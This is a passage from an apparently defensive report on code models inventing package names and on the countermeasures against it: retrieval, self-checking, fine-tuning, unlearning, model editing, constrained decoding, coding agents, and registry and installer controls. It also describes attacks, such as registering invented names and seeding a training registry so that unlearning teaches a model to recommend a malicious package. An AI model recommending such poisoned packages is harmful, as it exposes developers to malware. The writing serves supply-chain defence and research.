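A wrong name can also pass an existence check by coincidence. A Python program that uses tabula-py, a package for reading tables in PDF files, contains the line "import tabula". Anyone who guesses the package's name from that line will get tabula, a real but unrelated package. In Raj and Sahu's experiment, tabula appeared four times in the models' code and passed the check every time.

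### Making models invent fewer names

Spracklen and colleagues tried three defences on two open-weight models. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B had been among the better models in their main experiment, and CodeLlama 7B among the worst.

- **Retrieval** adds relevant facts to the prompt before the model answers. The team took the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and had another model write questions that each package could help answer. For every new prompt, a search program then added the five closest matches from a collection of 65,000.
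- **Self-checking** asks the model whether the packages it has just named are real. If the model says that one is not, it must answer again without that package, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on selected examples. The team used 560,000 answers from the main experiment, after removing the invented packages.

| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B, per mention | CodeLlama 7B, per mention |
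|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking did little for CodeLlama because it tends to classify almost any package name as valid. Fine-tuning worked best for both models, and adding the other two methods to it helped only slightly more.

However, fine-tuning made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested the same fine-tuned models and found a similar drop for DeepSeek (72.6% to 45.7%) and a larger drop for CodeLlama than in the first test (18.3% to 4.3%). The fine-tuned models also often did not follow instructions about answer format.

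Retrieval avoids this drawback because it leaves the model unchanged, but its benefit depends on the language. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open-weight models to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. In Python, retrieval cut the average hallucination rate per mention from 24.7% to 11.5%. In JavaScript, it made seven of the eight models worse, and the average rate rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a fault in their npm search index or its settings, which suggests anyone who deploys retrieval should test it on each registry separately.

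They also tested ways of changing how a model picks its next word. Always taking the most probable word lowered the Python hallucination rate to 19.3%, about as much as self-checking did. DoLa, which compares predictions from a model's early and late layers, raised it to 32.3%. DoLa is meant to make models more factual in ordinary prose, but that benefit evidently does not carry over to package names.

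When a prompt already contained a false package name, either retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest hallucination rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. The best result was for Gemma 4B in Python, where retrieval cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. Most other rates stayed far higher, so an assistant is still fairly likely to repeat a false name that a user pastes in.

Djire and colleagues also found a measurement error that affects comparisons between defences. Modules such as os and math come with Python and are not on PyPI, so a simple registry check wrongly counts them as hallucinated. In this experiment, the error would have added 7.6 percentage points to the Python hallucination rate with no defence and 9.4 points to the rate with self-checking. It would also have made self-checking look slightly worse than always choosing the most probable word, when it was slightly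 better. The size of the error depends on how often models list such modules, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the results of other studies.

The evidence on Rust, a language used for systems software, is mixed. In Djire and colleagues' tests, retrieval lowered hallucination rates for Rust by an average of 24.9 points. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) report in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* that neither retrieval nor self-checking was effective. Different tasks may explain the disagreement, because Zheng and colleagues looked for invented names in finished code, while Djire and colleagues tested retrieval only on requests for a list of packages.

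### Retraining with less damage

Two newer methods are designed to give the benefit of fine-tuning without the loss of programming ability. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, adaptive unlearning. The model answers a set of prompts, and a program checks every package it names against a copy of PyPI's package list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

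This training cut the hallucination rate from 21.23% to 2.56% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 27.75% to 6.13% in a 16-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The team trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced invented packages, and tested on 40 reworded versions of the same prompts. The improvement therefore survives rewording, but the results don't show whether it extends to new programming tasks.

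An attacker could also exploit the method by registering an invented name before training starts. The program would then count that name as real, and training would make the model more likely to recommend it. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. The researchers propose training only on a copy of the registry that someone has audited for such packages.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by counting a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ended. Packages that attackers register after that date therefore still count as hallucinations, but so do legitimate new ones.

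The researchers' method finds the five parts of the model that most affect its preference for invented names over real ones, and trains a small add-on only for those parts. The add-on is about 731 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model. They trained it on 50 prompts at a time and tested it on hundreds of others. The model had previously invented names in most of its answers to each of these prompts. The average hallucination rate across three models fell from 44.2% to 15.3%, a 65.4% reduction. HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

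The model was trained on requests for lists of packages, and the benefit shrank on other tasks. The hallucination rate fell by only 34.0% when the model wrote install commands and 12.8% when it wrote code. A low rate can also be misleading. In the same experiments, one model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts invented no packages in its install commands, but it named no real ones either.

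### Allowing only listed names

PackMonitor, which Liu and colleagues built, prevents the model from writing unlisted package names in an install command, without trying to improve the model's knowledge.

1. Before anyone uses the model, a program turns a list of PyPI's 706,618 package names into a map of which characters can follow each partial name.
2. While the model writes an answer, the program watches for a "pip install" command inside a block of code. It leaves all other text alone.
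3. When the model begins a package name, the program works out which continuations could still lead to a listed name. It sets the probability of every other continuation to zero.
4. The model can end the name only where it matches a complete entry on the list.

In tests on five open-weight models, this reduced the rate of invented names in install commands to zero. It made answers 7% to 28% slower and left HumanEval scores unchanged.

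Restricting a model to a list of package names guarantees only that any name it writes is on the list. A model that would have invented a name must now write an existing one, which may be wrong for the task. For example, PyPI has both "tabula" and "tabula-py", so the model can still choose the wrong one. The list also includes packages that attackers had registered when it was compiled, unless someone has removed them. An old list leaves out recent malicious packages and recent legitimate ones, and updating it adds both.

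PackMonitor also does not cover import statements, files that list a project's dependencies, or the work of coding agents. It has to change the model's word probabilities directly, so the company running a commercial model could add it, but customers generally could not.

Raj and Sahu's detector tries to catch names that pass an existence check. It looks up each name on PyPI and, if the package exists, uses a second program to check whether it looks suspicious. If either step flags a name, the model tries again, and after repeated failures a larger model takes over. This process produced code with no flagged names for 228 of 300 prompts. The larger model helped in only 14 of the 85 cases it received, probably because both models belong to the Llama family and make many of the same mistakes.

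The second program relies mostly on how many maintainers PyPI lists for a package and whether there is a link to GitHub. A simple rule using only these two facts worked about as well. Raj and Sahu did not test against an attacker who fills in these details, and adding a GitHub link takes seconds.

Churilov found that about 1% of invented names had since been registered. That is a much better guide to the share of invented names that have been registered than the detector's results, in which 90 of the 179 flagged names already existed on PyPI. Of those 90 flags, 36 were for "pil", Pillow's module name, and another 18 were for names such as tabula and skimage, which are also the correct module names of well-known packages. The detector reads import statements, so correct code could have triggered all 54.

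### Coding agents with lookup tools

A coding agent can search the web or read documentation before it chooses a package. Park's *Slopsquatting* describes a 2025 test by the security company Trend Micro of whether this helps. A program wrote 100 web-development tasks, each combining at least four specialised areas and asking for the latest Python libraries, and eleven models attempted them all. Park then took the ten tasks that produced the most invented package names and ran them by hand in Claude Code (Anthropic's agent), Codex CLI (OpenAI's agent) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent). Cursor had extra tools for looking up documentation, searching the web and breaking a task into steps.

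On difficult tasks, the models alone typically invented two to four package names, and the agents one or two. According to Park, the agents reduced the number by roughly half. Cursor did best but still invented a name occasionally, sometimes by using the name of a JavaScript package in a Python program.

This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, so a fresh attempt would probably have gone somewhat better even without tools. Cursor also selected a model automatically for each request, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its tools from the model's. All the models tested are now more than a year old. The direction of the result is plausible, though, and agrees with the much lower error rates that Spira and colleagues found when assistants searched the web for code repositories.

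Agents can also discover that a package doesn't exist when the install command fails, and then look for an alternative. This corrects harmless mistakes but gives no protection once an attacker has registered the name.

### What registries can block

A registry can stop an attack by blocking registration of the hallucinated name. PyPI keeps a list of blocked names and npm holds the names of some removed malware, but neither measure helps with a hallucinated name that the registry doesn't know about.

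A registry could prompt popular models and block the package names they invent. That would be practical for the 104 names that all five models Churilov tested invented, but not for the 205,474 names in the 2024 study. New models would also invent new names, and a long blocklist would prevent developers from using those names for legitimate packages.

Registries can protect many package names at once by restricting who may publish under a prefix. Microsoft's .NET registry lets owners reserve prefixes, although anyone can still register a name without a reserved prefix. npm similarly protects names that begin with an organization's prefix, but people and models sometimes omit the prefix, as downloads of the unprefixed openapi-generator-cli showed.

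Go packages are named by the address where their code is hosted, so an attacker can't publish a hallucinated package under someone else's GitHub account. But if the account name is also hallucinated, the attacker can create that account.

### What installers and companies can block

Controls at installation apply whether the package name came from a model, an old README or a typing error. Some installers, including pnpm for npm packages and uv for Python, can refuse any release younger than a chosen age. The delay gives researchers and registries time to find and remove malware, but it does not help if nobody notices the malware in time. A release's age can also mislead when the package fetches more code from elsewhere, as the PhantomRaven packages did, because the attacker can change that code later without publishing a new release.

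Some defences act later in the attack by restricting the code that runs during installation. Examples are npm 12's default and pip's option to refuse source distributions. The attacker's code can still run when a program imports the package.

The *Secure installs* page in pip's documentation recommends listing every package with its exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. pip then refuses any package that is not on the list or does not match its hash. npm's "npm ci" command installs only what a project's lock file records. A newly invented name is on neither list, so the installation fails. But if a developer or an agent adds the attacker's package to the list, its hash will match from then on. These lists therefore protect against a new package only if somebody reviews every change to them, including changes made by an agent.

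A company can go further and run an internal registry that contains only approved packages. An invented name then fails to install even if an attacker has registered it publicly. This is the strongest of these controls, provided that the internal registry does not automatically fetch missing packages from the public one and that developers' tools cannot bypass it. However, somebody has to assess every new package. Spracklen and colleagues consider even a list of popular packages crude and in need of constant updating.

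Both approaches depend on the person who approves new packages. A reviewer who only confirms that a package exists, or that its documentation looks professional, could approve an attacker's package. It is safer to check which package the makers of the software it is supposed to work with recommend. In Lanyado's example, the reviewer would have found arangojs in ArangoDB's own documentation, even if an attacker had registered arangodb, the name the model suggested.
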